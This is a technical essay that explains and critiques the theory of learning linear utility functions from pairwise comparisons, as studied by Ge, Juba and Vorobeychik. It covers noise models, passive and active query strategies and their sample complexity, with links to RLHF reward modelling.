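# Vorobeychik, Ge and Juba on learning linear utility functions from pairwise comparisons

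## The learning problem and its two goals

A utility function assigns each option a number, and a person choosing between two options prefers the one with the higher number. Few people can say what their numbers are, but most can tell which of two options they like better. Psychologists and economists have tried for about a century to infer utility functions from such answers, always in roughly the same way. They show someone two options, record the choice, and repeat this with other pairs.

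The method now has a large industrial use in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), one of the stages in training a chatbot. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, breaks RLHF into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. Next they collect human judgements about which of two responses is better, and use them to fit a reward model, a learned function that scores responses. Then they train the language model to produce responses that score well. The second step is fairly ordinary statistics, which *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes as logistic regression on differences between rewards. Fitting adjusts the scores until the responses people chose tend to score higher than the ones they rejected. Only differences between scores matter, so adding 5 to every score would change nothing, and a score of 3.2 has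 no meaning by itself.

In May 2024, Luise Ge, Brendan Juba and Yevgeniy Vorobeychik of Washington University in St. Louis asked what one can learn from such answers and how many answers it takes. Their paper, *Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries*, is entirely theoretical. Ge was then a doctoral student advised by Vorobeychik and Juba. They revised the preprint in June 2024. The paper appeared at SCaLA 2024, a workshop on social choice and learning algorithms at the multi-agent systems conference AAMAS in Auckland, and the Algorithmic Decision Theory conference accepted a one-page abstract later that year. Ge lists no journal or full conference version.

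### Features, weights and margins

Much of the older theory concerns a fixed list of candidates. That is no help with chatbot responses, since nobody can list them all, and a learner has to say something about responses that no one has compared yet. Features make this possible. Each option x comes with a known list of m numbers between 0 and 1, written φ(x), and its utility is a weighted sum of them:

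u(x) = w·φ(x) = w₁φ₁(x) + … + w_mφ_m(x)

The learner knows φ and wants to find out about w, the weights. These are non-negative and sum to 1.

Suppose the options are two answers to a factual question, and the three features are accuracy, courtesy and brevity. The first answer has features (0.2, 0.7, 0.7), so it is mostly wrong but polite and short. The second has features (0.7, 0.2, 0.2), so it is mostly right but rude and long-winded. If the true weights are (0.62, 0.27, 0.11), the first answer has utility 0.39 and the second has utility 0.51.

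The feature difference, Δ, is the second option's features minus the first's, here (0.5, −0.5, −0.5). The margin is the difference in utility, w·Δ, which is 0.31 − 0.135 − 0.055 = 0.12. The margin is positive, so someone who never makes mistakes picks the second option.

Because the weights sum to 1, the margin for this pair is w₁ − 0.5. The learner can therefore infer from that choice only that accuracy carries more than half of the total weight. Courtesy and brevity could split the rest in any way.

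Requiring the weights to sum to 1 mostly fixes the unit of measurement, since doubling every weight would not change any error-free choice. It also means that any two of three weights determine the third. Requiring the weights to be non-negative assumes that people never like an option less for having more of a feature. A modeller therefore has to code undesirable features in reverse, for example by using the share of claims that are true rather than the share that are false. Features that people want in moderation, such as length, need more than one coordinate.

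Linearity is less restrictive than it looks, because φ can be arbitrarily complicated. In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) point out that a reward model that takes a weighted sum of an embedding layer's outputs is linear once that layer is frozen. An embedding is the list of numbers a neural network computes to represent a piece of text. If training also changes the embedding, the linear theory no longer covers the whole procedure. Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik leave utility functions with a full neural network architecture to future work.

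### Noise

Real people waver and misread things, so the same person may answer the same question differently on two occasions. The usual way to model this is to suppose that people see each option's utility plus a random disturbance, and choose whichever option looks better at that moment. They pick the second option when

u(x′) + disturbance(x′) ≥ u(x) + disturbance(x),

which is the same as saying that the disturbance to the first option minus the disturbance to the second is no bigger than the margin. If F is the cumulative distribution function of that difference, meaning the probability that it falls at or below a given value, then the second option wins with probability F(w·Δ). F is the noise model.

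The Bradley–Terry model, standard in reward modelling, takes F to be the logistic function, F(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The Thurstone–Mosteller model uses the standard normal cumulative distribution function instead. Both functions equal 1/2 at a margin of zero and increase with the margin, so the better option is always more likely to be chosen, and mistakes are most common when the margin is small.

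Under standard Bradley–Terry, the second of the two answers above wins with probability F(0.12) = 0.53, barely better than a coin toss. The probability of a correct choice is not much higher for easier pairs, because the margin is a weighted average of the entries of Δ, which lie between −1 and 1, and so cannot exceed 1. The margin equals 1 only if the better option scores 1 on every feature that carries any weight and the worse option scores 0 on all of them. Even then, people choose correctly only 73% of the time under this model.

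| Margin | Bradley–Terry | Thurstone–Mosteller | Bradley–Terry, margin multiplied by 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.77 |
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.99 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.84 | over 0.999 |

The last column shows the obvious fix, which multiplies the margin by a scale factor β to give F(β w·Δ). A large β describes careful people with clear preferences, and a β near zero describes people who answer almost at random. Under the standard model, someone would have to repeat the comparison of the two answers about 750 times, with independent noise each time, for the majority verdict to be right 95% of the time. With β = 10, nine repetitions are enough.

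So with noisy answers, the rule that weights sum to 1 sets the unit and, together with the standard logistic function, also fixes how unreliable people are. An ordinary reward model instead learns the scale of its scores from the data, with no such cap on their spread. Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik's general setup allows a scale factor, since F can be any suitable function that the learner knows in advance, but their Bradley–Terry results use the standard logistic function, so any practical numbers taken from those results assume this fixed scale.

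### Predicting choices and recovering weights

One of two possible goals for a learner is to predict comparisons correctly. The prediction error of a learned utility function is the probability that it orders a new random pair, drawn from the same distribution as the training pairs, differently from the true utility function.

Prediction error is measured against the true utility, not against people's noisy answers. A learner with exactly the right weights has a prediction error of zero, yet it would match only 53% of fresh answers about the two example responses. Under standard Bradley–Terry, its expected agreement with fresh answers could not exceed 73% on any set of pairs. A learner that got the example pair backwards would still match 47%. Developers cannot see the true utility, so what they measure is closer to agreement with noisy answers. *From Approximation to Emergence* recommends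 held-out pairwise accuracy, meaning agreement with recorded choices that the fitting procedure never saw, along with calibration and downstream behaviour. Low held-out accuracy may mean that the reward model is bad, or that it is good but people's answers are noisy.

The other aim is to recover the weights themselves. Estimation error is the Euclidean distance between the learned and true weights, written ε below when it is the target. (Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik's formal definition squares this distance.) The distance ranges from 0 to √2, about 1.41. The maximum occurs when the learned weights are all on one feature and the true weights are all on another.

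The two measures can disagree about which of two guesses is better:

| Learned weights | Distance from (0.62, 0.27, 0.11) | Margin on the example pair | Order |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.90, 0.05, 0.05) | 0.36 | 0.40 | right |
| (0.48, 0.34, 0.18) | 0.17 | −0.02 | wrong |

The first guess greatly overstates the weight on accuracy but still orders the pair correctly. The second is much closer to the true weight, but it orders the pair incorrectly because it is on the wrong side of w₁ = 0.5. If every pair in the distribution traded accuracy against the other two features in the same proportion, the first guess would have zero prediction error, and further testing on such pairs would never show that its weights are wrong.

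Two nearby weight vectors give nearby margins, so a small estimation error guarantees the right order on every pair whose margin is not tiny. For the example pair, any estimate that sums to 1 and lies within about 0.147 of the true weights orders it correctly. The guarantee holds even for kinds of pair that never occurred in the training data. A low prediction error doesn't guarantee the right order on those pairs, which is the main reason to care about the weights when the immediate task is only to rank things.

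### Who picks the questions

In passive learning, the learner receives comparisons drawn independently from a distribution over pairs that it does not control. In active learning, the learner chooses each comparison based on earlier answers. Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik study a strong form of active learning called query synthesis, in which the learner may construct any pair instead of choosing from an existing pool.

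Sample complexity is the number of answered comparisons a learner needs. Passive learning requires that, for any target error ε and failure probability δ, there is some number of comparisons after which the learner's error, whichever of the two is being considered, is at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ. The definition allows for failure because a random sample can always turn out to be very uninformative. It also requires this guarantee under every distribution of pairs, which is demanding, and some of the paper's positive results hold only for well-behaved distributions.

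Learning is "efficient" if the number of comparisons needed grows no faster than a polynomial in 1/ε, 1/δ and the number of features m. If the number grows like m², going from 10 features to 20 multiplies it by four. If it grows like 2^m, the same change takes it from about a thousand to about a million, and learning a reward model with hundreds of features is infeasible. Efficiency here refers to the number of comparisons, not the time a computer takes to process them.

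The learning problem has eight cases, because there are two goals, two ways of getting comparisons, and answers with or without noise. The results differ between the two goals when comparisons arrive at random, and they change again when the learner can choose the comparisons.

Active elicitation is an established subject outside AI. *Coordinate-wise Polyhedral Method for Eliciting Multivariate Linear Utility and Univariate Nonlinear Utility* (2026) treats it as an interview in which a modeller designs two products, asks a decision maker which is better, and uses the answer to narrow down the possible utility functions. Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik think RLHF is much closer to active learning than to passive learning, because developers carefully construct their pairs before they collect any preferences. This seems half right. Developers who curate a batch in advance can pick informative pairs,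 but they can't change the next question after each answer, as the active learner in the proofs does.

### One utility function for everybody

All of this assumes that every answer comes from the same utility function. That is natural enough for an interview with one customer, and *Coordinate-wise Polyhedral Method* also assumes it, and further assumes that the customer never errs. But RLHF datasets usually pool answers from many annotators, often with no record of who gave which answer.

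Suppose 53% of annotators choose the accurate answer in the example pair and 47% choose the polite one. If all annotators share one utility function and their responses have standard Bradley–Terry noise, then they all slightly prefer the accurate answer, by a margin of 0.12, and 47% chose the polite one by mistake. The same split would occur without any mistakes if 53% of annotators put more than half their weight on accuracy and 47% put less. Responses to this pair alone cannot show which explanation is right. In *Lecture 8*, a 2026 lecture on preference data, Lambert lists whether disagreement is noise or signal among the field's open questions.

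Vorobeychik, Ge and various co-authors have since used the same linear model for the second story, giving each person their own weights. In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (NeurIPS 2024), Ge and colleagues prove that standard reward fitting, including Bradley–Terry, can rank one response above another that everyone prefers, and can also overrule a consistent majority. They construct a different rule that avoids both failures. In *Optimized Distortion in Linear Social Choice*, Ge, Kehne and Vorobeychik (2026) ask how much total utility a group can lose when a voting rule uses only people's rankings and not the strength of their preferences. They find that with d features, the best randomised rule keeps the worst-case ratio of the highest achievable total utility to the rule's expected total on the order of √d, regardless of the number of options or voters.

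*Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2026) states that the 2024 work on learning utilities deals with a single preference and treats disagreement as noise. It shows that one well-chosen comparison per person is enough to estimate a population's average weights, but cannot reveal how widely people differ. Two comparisons per person can recover the whole distribution of weights.

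## Proofs about comparisons drawn at random

A passive learner learns from whatever comparisons it is given. Ge and colleagues prove that such a learner can predict error-free answers, but that prediction can fail when answers are noisy, and that even error-free answers can fail to reveal the weights. Both failures rely on fairly contrived distributions of pairs, so how much they matter depends on how easily they can be avoided.

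### Predicting error-free answers

Someone who never errs picks the second option whenever w·Δ is positive. So each comparison is a point, Δ, with a yes-or-no label, and the true weights define a flat boundary through the origin with the yes points on one side and the no points on the other. Each side is a halfspace, and learning halfspaces from labelled points is one of the oldest problems in machine learning. Theorem 1 simply applies the known answer. The learner needs a number of comparisons of order

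(m + log(1/δ)) / error,

where δ is the allowed chance of failure. For ten features, 5% error and 95% confidence this is (10 + 3)/0.05, or about 260, up to a constant that the theorem leaves open.

The basic method is to find any weights that reproduce all the recorded answers, which linear programming does quickly. Such weights should predict well because a weight vector that misorders more than 5% of pairs has a chance below 0.95²⁶⁰, or about two in a million, of ordering 260 random comparisons correctly. Infinitely many weight vectors are this bad, but 260 comparisons can only sort them into a limited number of groups, and the m in the formula accounts for that number.

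The formula is right, but Ge and colleagues cite a 1989 paper for it, and that paper's bound multiplies m by an extra log(1/error), which would raise 260 to about 660. Learning is efficient with or without this factor. Bousquet, Hanneke and colleagues (2020), in *Proper Learning, Helly Number, and an Optimal SVM Bound*, removed it for support vector machines, which choose the boundary with the widest gap to the nearest points. Kontorovich and Larsen (2026), in *A Fine-Grained Understanding of Uniform Convergence for Halfspaces*, prove that for general halfspaces in three or more dimensions, an arbitrary boundary that fits the data can still require the factor. In two dimensions, they find that with probability 1 − δ, every boundary that fits n examples has error at most ln(2/δ)/n. With two features, 74 comparisons therefore guarantee at most 5% error at 95% confidence, with no hidden constant.

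### Near-ties

Known algorithms would still learn efficiently despite noise if people gave the wrong answer 10% of the time on every pair. But under Bradley–Terry, and under any noise model where F is continuous at zero, the error rate approaches 50% as the margin shrinks, and Theorem 2 relies on this.

Suppose the distribution produces the same pair every time, with Δ = (s, −s) for some tiny s. Someone who cares only about the first feature prefers the second option by a margin of s, and someone who cares only about the second feature prefers the first option by the same margin. With only one pair in play, the learner's prediction error is either 0 or 1. It has to work out which person is answering, and the answers are almost coin tosses:

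| Margin | Chance of a correct answer | Answers needed for a 95% reliable majority |
|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 0.53 | 750 |
| 0.01 | 0.5025 | 108,000 |
| 0.001 | 0.50025 | 10.8 million |

No other method would do much better than majority voting. In *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, Xing (2026) proves a lower bound on the number of answers any procedure needs, which is 32,400 at a margin of 0.01.

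Ge and colleagues choose the near-tie to suit the target error and conclude that the number of comparisons grows exponentially in 1/error. Their construction supports a stronger conclusion, that learning in their sense is impossible at any sample size. The margin can always be made smaller, so for any sample size there is a pair for which it is too small.

A learner that misorders a near-tie loses almost no utility, so this is less serious than it sounds. Prediction error counts a mistake at a margin of 0.001 the same as one at 0.5, although the first reduces utility by 0.001 and the second by 0.5.

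Measured in utility, the impossibility disappears. If the learned weights order a pair wrongly, the learned margin and the true margin have opposite signs, so the true margin is no larger than the error in the learned one. The average utility lost to misordering is therefore at most the root-mean-square error in the margins. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, bound exactly that quantity for Bradley–Terry answers. They use maximum likelihood, which picks the weights that make the recorded answers most probable. Over the pairs in the data, the error is at most a constant times

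√((m + log(1/δ)) / n),

whatever those pairs look like. With ten features, 95% confidence and 10,000 comparisons, the square root is 0.036. A standard concentration argument extends the bound to fresh pairs from the same distribution, up to a logarithmic factor. So a reward model that failed only in the way Theorem 2 describes would be a perfectly good reward model.

### When near-ties are rare

Theorem 4 keeps the original error measure and restricts the distribution instead. It relies on a condition named after the statistician Alexandre Tsybakov, which limits how many pairs are close to coin tosses. For every t up to 1/2, the share of pairs with an error rate of at least 1/2 − t must be at most

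A·t^(α/(1−α)),

for some constant A and some α between 0 and 1. If α is close to 1, near-ties are very scarce. If α is close to 0, the condition hardly restricts anything.

Under Bradley–Terry, the condition holds with α = 1/2 whenever the margins have a bounded density, meaning they do not concentrate at any one value. To prove this, let U be the largest value of the density.

1. At margin z the error rate is 1 − F(|z|), so it is within t of 1/2 exactly when F(|z|) − 1/2 ≤ t.
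2. Between 0 and 1 the logistic curve lies above the straight line joining its endpoints, 0.5 and 0.731. Hence F(|z|) − 1/2 ≥ 0.231|z|, and every pair in question has |z| ≤ 4.33t.
3. Those margins fill an interval of length 8.66t, which has probability at most 8.66Ut.

This is Tsybakov's condition with A = 8.66U and exponent 1, which corresponds to α = 1/2. If margins are uniform between −1 and 1, for example, U is 1/2 and the bound says that at most 22% of pairs have error rates of 45% or more. The true share is 20%. (The printed proof of Theorem 4 has a tail term that does not vanish as the margin shrinks, and a reversed inequality; this route avoids both.)

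*A Polynomial Time Algorithm for Learning Halfspaces with Tsybakov Noise* (Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues, 2020) gives an algorithm that learns the boundary from a polynomial number of examples when the condition holds and the points are "well-behaved". Roughly, the feature differences must spread equally in all directions, without heavy tails, clumps or a hole around the origin. Since features are bounded, this requirement also gives the margins a bounded density.

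The number of examples that any method needs rises steeply as α falls, because it is a polynomial in m and 1/error^(1/α). At 5% error, 1/error^(1/α) is 400 for α = 1/2 and about 10 trillion for α = 0.1. A dataset would not satisfy the condition if a fixed share of its pairs consisted of two nearly identical items, with margins arbitrarily close to zero.

Clear preferences also help when the learner picks the best response to a prompt. In *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks*, Luo, Ge and colleagues (2025) apply a Tsybakov-type condition to the gap between the best response and its rivals. They use the squared error of the reward estimates to bound the reward lost by picking the response with the highest estimate. The condition changes this bound from the squared error to the power 1/3 to the squared error to the power 1/(3 − 2α). For a squared error of 0.001,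 and ignoring constants, that lowers the bound from 0.1 to about 0.03 at α = 1/2. The improvement doesn't depend on the method used to fit the reward model, so it also applies to neural networks.

### Recovering weights from error-free answers

Prediction is easier without noise, but recovering the weights without noise can be impossible. The construction in Theorem 8 uses dominated pairs, in which one option is better on every feature. Because weights are never negative, everyone prefers that option, so the answers give no information about the weights.

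A person with weights (0.8, 0.2) and a person with weights (0.2, 0.8) would agree on every one of a million dominated pairs. But between (1, 0) and (0, 1), the first person prefers (1, 0), with utility 0.8 against 0.2, and the second prefers (0, 1) by the same margin. The two weight vectors are 0.85 apart, so any single estimate is at least 0.42 away from one of them.

Ge and colleagues use the extreme weights (1, 0) and (0, 1), which are √2 apart. Any learner is off by at least 0.71 for at least one of the two, with probability at least a half. The theorem as printed covers every target error below 1, which is slightly too strong, because with two features a learner that always guesses (0.5, 0.5) is never off by more than 0.71, or 0.5 in the squared distance that the paper uses.

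The theorem shows that comparisons drawn from some distributions don't reveal the weights, but most distributions don't have this problem. If the feature differences point in all directions equally often, two weight vectors disagree on a share of pairs equal to the angle between them divided by 180°. The angle between (0.8, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.8) is 62°, so two people with these weights would disagree on 34% of pairs. Under such a distribution, low prediction error implies accurate weights. A learner with 5% error, for example, has the direction of the weights right to within 9°. Theorem 1 therefore also covers estimation in this case.

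Real pairs presumably lie in between. When a good answer is compared with a bad one, the bad one is often close to dominated, and the learner gets little information about trade-offs from the comparison if people never make mistakes.

### How noise can help

Suppose the same two people now make mistakes according to the Bradley–Terry model, and consider the dominated pair with Δ = (0.9, 0.1). The person with weights (0.8, 0.2) has a margin of 0.74 and picks the better option 68% of the time. The person with weights (0.2, 0.8) has a margin of 0.26 and picks it 56% of the time. If they made no mistakes, both would always pick the better option, so no number of answers to this question could tell them apart. But given these error rates, about 200 independent answers are enough to tell which of them is answering, with 95% confidence.

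This works because people make fewer mistakes when they prefer one option more strongly. If the learner knows F, it can convert a choice frequency into a margin, which gives a linear equation in the weights. Here a frequency of 68% corresponds to a margin of 0.74, so 0.9w₁ + 0.1w₂ = 0.74. Since the weights sum to 1, w₁ is 0.8.

With more features, one equation is not enough to determine all the weights. In the earlier example, the margin between the two factual answers determines only the weight on accuracy. In their slides, Ge and colleagues give a single pair repeated forever as a case where estimation fails, with or without noise.

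The data therefore need coverage, meaning that the feature differences must vary in every direction. The usual measure is the smallest eigenvalue of their covariance matrix, which is the average squared length of Δ along the direction where the data vary least. Call it λ. The bound from Zhu and colleagues controls the error in the margins, and dividing it by √λ turns it into a bound on the distance between learned and true weights:

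distance ≤ constant × √((m + log(1/δ)) / (λn)).

If the two options in each pair have independent features, uniform between 0 and 1, then λ is 1/6. Ten features, 95% confidence and a target distance of 0.1 then take about 7,800 comparisons, up to the constant. Halving the target distance multiplies that by four. If the options in every pair were ten times more alike, λ would fall by a factor of 100 and the number would rise to 780,000. (The smallest eigenvalue asks for slightly too much. Errors in weights that sum to 1 must themselves sum to 0, so the data need not vary along the direction where all features improve equally.)

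Poor coverage is much more dangerous than a near-tie, because a learner looking for the highest score may choose an option that the data barely cover. Zhu and colleagues construct a case with four options in which picking the one with the highest estimated reward loses at least 0.1 on average, however many comparisons there are. They avoid this loss by lowering the estimated rewards of options that the data cover poorly.

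Theorem 7 extends the estimation result beyond Bradley–Terry, to any noise model for which

F′(z)² − F″(z)·F(z) ≥ γ > 0 for all z.

No noise model satisfies this condition as stated. It would force the logarithm of F to curve downwards by at least a fixed amount everywhere, so F would eventually have to decrease, which a cumulative distribution function can't do. For the logistic function, the left side equals F³(1 − F), which goes to zero for large positive and negative margins. But margins always lie between −1 and 1, so the condition only needs to hold on that range, and there the logistic function satisfies it with γ of about 0.014. The proof also assumes that the density F′ is always smaller than F. This is false for Thurstone–Mosteller at a margin of −1, where F′ is 0.24 and F is 0.16, but correcting it changes only the constant. With the restricted range, the theorem holds for both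 standard models.

### When the noise model is unknown

All of this assumes that the learner knows how margins turn into mistakes. Suppose instead that the choice probability is F(β w·Δ) and the learner does not know the scale factor β. The 68% from the dominated pair then has more than one explanation. The person could have weights (0.8, 0.2) and β = 1, or weights (0.2, 0.8) and much greater care. A second pair helps only if β stays the same:

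| Weights | β on Δ = (0.9, 0.1) | β on Δ = (0.1, 0.9) | Predicted choices of the better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 0.2) | 1 | 1 | 68% and 56% |
| (0.2, 0.8) | 2.85 | 2.85 | 68% and 89% |
| (0.2, 0.8) | 2.85 | 0.35 | 68% and 56% |

If every annotator has the same β, the second pair distinguishes the two weightings. In general, the learner can estimate the product βw and, because the weights sum to 1, recover β by adding up its entries. Xing likewise finds that a shared level of attention only rescales the reward. The learner can also handle differences between annotators if the dataset records who gave each answer. *Finding the Signal in the Spam* (2026) fixes the scale by normalising the rewards, then estimates them jointly with a separate β for each annotator.

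The most serious problem is the one in the last row of the table. β can vary from comparison to comparison, because people may notice a factual error in one pair and miss an equally serious one in the next. Xing proves that if β varies freely, any rewards that agree with the majority on every pair can fit the data perfectly. We can then learn from the frequencies only which option people prefer, as in the error-free case, and dominated pairs become useless again. If people also have default tendencies, such as favouring whichever response comes first, and these also vary freely between pairs, then any rewards can fit the data.

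Fitting ordinary Bradley–Terry to such data can give the wrong ranking even if the majority is right about every pair. In Xing's example, A is better than B and B is better than C, but people notice the difference between B and C far more easily than the other two differences. The log-odds of choosing the better option are equal for A against B and A against C, and five times as large for B against C. B beats C so decisively that the best-fitting scores put B above A.

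Unknown variance causes a related difficulty. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, consider models that give each response both an average reward and a variance. Multiplying all averages and standard deviations by the same number leaves every choice probability unchanged. This is not serious by itself for linear utilities, because requiring the weights to sum to 1 already fixes the scale. Correlated disturbances are worse, because the noise in a comparison then depends on the pair, much as β does in the last row of the table. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (2025) proves that infinitely many combinations of means and covariances give the same pairwise probabilities.

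More comparisons of the same kind cannot fix this, but other data can. Fang and colleagues add two labels per response, recording whether its quality exceeds a low threshold and a high one. If a response passes a threshold of 0.3 in 84% of cases and a threshold of 0.7 in 50%, its average reward must be 0.7 and its standard deviation 0.4. They produced the labels with other reward models and with language models acting as judges, so the method inherits those judges' errors.

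Xing suggests using response times. In an experiment where 25 people made 31,854 comparisons of rotated bars, a single choice carried almost no information about the size of the difference (0.0001 bits), while the response time carried 0.035 bits. It is also unsafe to assume one β for everybody, since the estimates from the same data ranged from 0.45 to 2.70.

Xing tested the standard model, which gives each chatbot a single score, on 15,001 votes between 32 language models from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare anonymous responses. The test rejected the hypothesis that any such set of scores explains the votes (p = 0.008), but the best set lost only 0.0034 bits per comparison. The votes also mix many prompts and voters, which could produce the same pattern without any lapse of attention. Even a good fit would not have ruled out such distortion, since attention and default tendencies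 can distort the scores without affecting the fit.

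## Proofs about comparisons the learner chooses

The failures with random comparisons came from dominated pairs and endless repeats of one uninformative pair, and a learner that chooses its own comparisons can avoid both. Ge and colleagues prove that such a learner can recover the weights efficiently, with or without noise. They rely on earlier work on halfspaces for prediction, so their new proofs are all about estimation. Without noise, the estimate converges much faster with chosen comparisons than with random ones. They also claim an advantage with noise, but they base that claim on a miscalculation.

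### Cutting down the possible weights

Before any answers arrive, the true weights could be any non-negative numbers that sum to 1. With three features, these weight vectors form a triangle, and each corner puts all the weight on one feature. An error-free answer rules out every weight vector that would have led to the opposite choice, and the remaining set is called the version space. Each comparison corresponds to a straight line where the margin is zero, and the answer shows which side of the line the true weights are on. If the line misses the version space, the learner already knows the answer. Dominated pairs are uninformative for this reason, since their lines never enter the triangle.

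A learner that chooses the pair can put the line wherever it likes. Suppose the feature difference is (1−c, −c, −c). Because the weights sum to 1, the margin is

(1−c)w₁ − cw₂ − cw₃ = w₁ − c(w₁ + w₂ + w₃) = w₁ − c,

so the person prefers the second option exactly when the first weight exceeds c.

Take the weights (0.62, 0.27, 0.11) again, which the learner doesn't know.

1. With c = 0.5 the difference is (0.5, −0.5, −0.5), the same as for the two factual answers. The margin is 0.12, the person picks the second option, and w₁ must be between 0.5 and 1.
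2. With c = 0.75 the difference is (0.25, −0.75, −0.75). The margin is −0.13, the person picks the first option, and w₁ must be between 0.5 and 0.75.

Each further question halves the range again. The learner can then do the same for the second weight and get the third by subtraction.

For any c strictly between 0 and 1, the difference has both positive and negative entries, so the person has to give up one thing to gain another. Any question that splits the version space involves such a trade-off, since otherwise everyone would answer it the same way.

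The printed algorithms have a small problem here. They always start from the option x = 0 and add the desired difference to its features. If the features are the option's own coordinates, a special case Ge and colleagues mention, this option scores 0 on every feature. Adding (0.5, −0.5, −0.5) would push two features below zero, and x = 0 can only be compared with options that dominate it. The learner should start further inside the feature range, or compare (0, c, c) with (1−c, 0, 0). These two options have the right difference and stay in range for every c.

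### How many questions it takes without noise

Theorem 9 states that this kind of bisection finds the weights to within a distance ε using on the order of

m·log(√m/ε)

questions. The proof bisects along m − 1 perpendicular axes, because fixing the sum of the weights leaves only m − 1 dimensions. It stops when the weights are trapped in a box with sides of length 2ε/√(m−1). The centre of such a box is within ε of every point inside it.

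For ten features and a target distance of 0.05, there are nine axes and the box has sides of 0.033. The version space starts at most √2 long in any direction, so six halvings per axis, or 54 questions, are enough. Bisecting nine of the weights directly would take 63 questions, because their errors add up in the tenth. The proof also holds if the learner misses its intended cut by up to a tenth of the current range. Each answer then removes at least 40% of the range instead of half, and the total rises to 72.

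For ten roughly equal weights, a distance of 0.05 is an angle of about 9°. Random comparisons pointing in all directions equally often would take about 260 answers to reach it, up to a constant factor. Halving the target distance doubles that number but adds only nine questions to the 54 needed when the learner chooses the comparisons.

Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, call the algorithm "attribute-wise binary search" and prove that any method needs at least on the order of m·log(1/ε) questions, so no other method can do much better. The bound holds because each answer can only distinguish between a few groups of weight vectors, and there are about (1/ε)^(m−1) vectors to tell apart.

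The gain depends on choosing each comparison based on earlier answers. A learner that fixed its cuts in advance would need 42 along each axis instead of six. Jamieson and Nowak (2011), in *Active Ranking using Pairwise Comparisons*, had already found the same thing for ranking. They assume that a person ranks n objects, located at known points in d-dimensional space, by distance from an unknown ideal point. With 100 objects in two dimensions, only about 12 million of the 100! orders are possible, so 24 yes-or-no answers could in principle identify the right one. Their algorithm goes through the objects in random order and skips every comparison whose answer follows from earlier ones. On average it needs on the order of d·log n comparisons, and in simulations with 100 objects it never used more than twice the theoretical minimum. A learner that picks pairs at random has to ask about nearly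 all of them. In the two-dimensional case, even asking about 70% of the 4,950 pairs would settle the ranking less than half the time.

### Repeating questions when answers are noisy

Bisection leads to near-ties, which people answer least reliably. In the example, the third question would use c = 0.625, and the true weight is 0.62, so the margin is only −0.005. For a 95% reliable majority, the first question needs 750 answers, the second would need about 640, and the third about 433,000.

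The algorithm in Theorem 10 therefore repeats each question T times and follows the majority only if it is clear. If the vote is too close, the true weights must be very near the cut, so the algorithm uses the cut as its estimate on that axis and moves on to the next. In the example, it would estimate 0.62 as 0.625.

How large T must be depends on p₀, the probability of a correct answer when the weights are ε/√(m−1) away from the cut. The number of repetitions is

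T = 4/(p₀ − ½)² × log(1/failure probability per question).

The slope of the logistic function at zero is 1/4, so under Bradley–Terry p₀ − ½ is about ε/(4√(m−1)), and

1/(p₀ − ½)² ≈ 16(m−1)/ε².

The theorem's stated rate covers only one question, without the factor of 4 and the logarithm. The algorithm asks on the order of m·log(√m/ε) questions, a factor that the proof includes but drops in its last line. With that factor restored, the total is on the order of m²/ε², up to logarithms.

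For ten features, a distance of 0.05 and 95% confidence, 16(m−1)/ε² is 57,600. Multiplying by 4 and by a logarithm of about 7 gives 1.6 million repetitions per question, so the 54 questions together could need 87 million answers. A vote between 49.8% and 50.2% counts as too close. A sharper inequality in the proof would roughly halve the total. A learner that stopped repeating once the majority was clear would need far fewer answers to the early questions, but the last question on each axis would usually still be a near-tie.

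So many answers are needed because of the near-ties, and noise alone would require far fewer. If people were right 90% of the time on every question, however close, asking each of the 54 questions nine times would be enough, for a total of 486 answers. Chen, Scheinberg and Xiong (2026), in *First-Order Information from Noisy Comparison Oracles*, call this a "bounded-error" model. They cite results showing that under this model, as with error-free answers, the number of comparisons needed to find the direction of a gradient grows only logarithmically as the target error shrinks. For a linear utility, the gradient points in the direction of the weight vector.

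### Checking the comparison with random questions

Corollary 11 applies Theorem 10 to Bradley–Terry and makes two claims. The first, that the number of answers is polynomial in 1/ε, m and log(1/δ), is true. The earlier straight-line bound on the logistic function gives p₀ − ½ ≥ 0.231ε/√(m−1), so 1/(p₀ − ½)² ≤ 19(m−1)/ε².

The second claim is that this beats passive learning, but the proof mistakenly uses exp(−ε/√(m−1)) instead of 1/(p₀ − ½)². In the example, the correct term is 57,600 and the mistaken one is 0.98. Multiplying the mistaken term by log(1/δ) gives a bound of about three answers for ten unknown weights, up to a constant. The bound stays at about three however small the target distance gets, even though the same paper's method needs 54 answers when nobody makes mistakes. The slides by Ge and colleagues contain the same comparison.

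The comparison also mixes two error measures. Its passive rate, (m + log(1/δ))/ε, is for squared distance, while the active proof uses plain distance. In plain distance, passive learning with good coverage needs on the order of m/ε² answers, and the active algorithm needs on the order of m²/ε². So once both mistakes are fixed, the active algorithm is worse by a factor of about m. It uses each answer to learn about a single axis, usually from a short feature difference, whereas a random pair gives some information about all the weights at once.

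### A limit on every choice of questions

The algorithm is wasteful, but even a better one could not improve on the order m/ε². The argument uses Fisher information, which measures how strongly the probabilities of the answers depend on the weights, and so how precisely the answers can determine the weights.

1. Under Bradley–Terry, an answer about a pair with difference Δ carries total information F(1 − F)·‖Δ‖², where F is the probability of choosing the second option and ‖Δ‖ is the length of Δ. F(1 − F) is at most 1/4. The squared length is at most m, because every entry is between −1 and 1. So one answer carries at most m/4.
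2. This holds for every possible pair, including one picked in the light of earlier answers. Information adds up across answers, so n of them carry at most nm/4.
3. There are m − 1 unknowns. The mean squared error is smallest when the information is spread evenly over them, and is then (m−1)² divided by the total information.
4. To bring the root-mean-square distance down to ε, the learner therefore needs at least 4(m−1)²/(mε²) answers, which is about 4m/ε².

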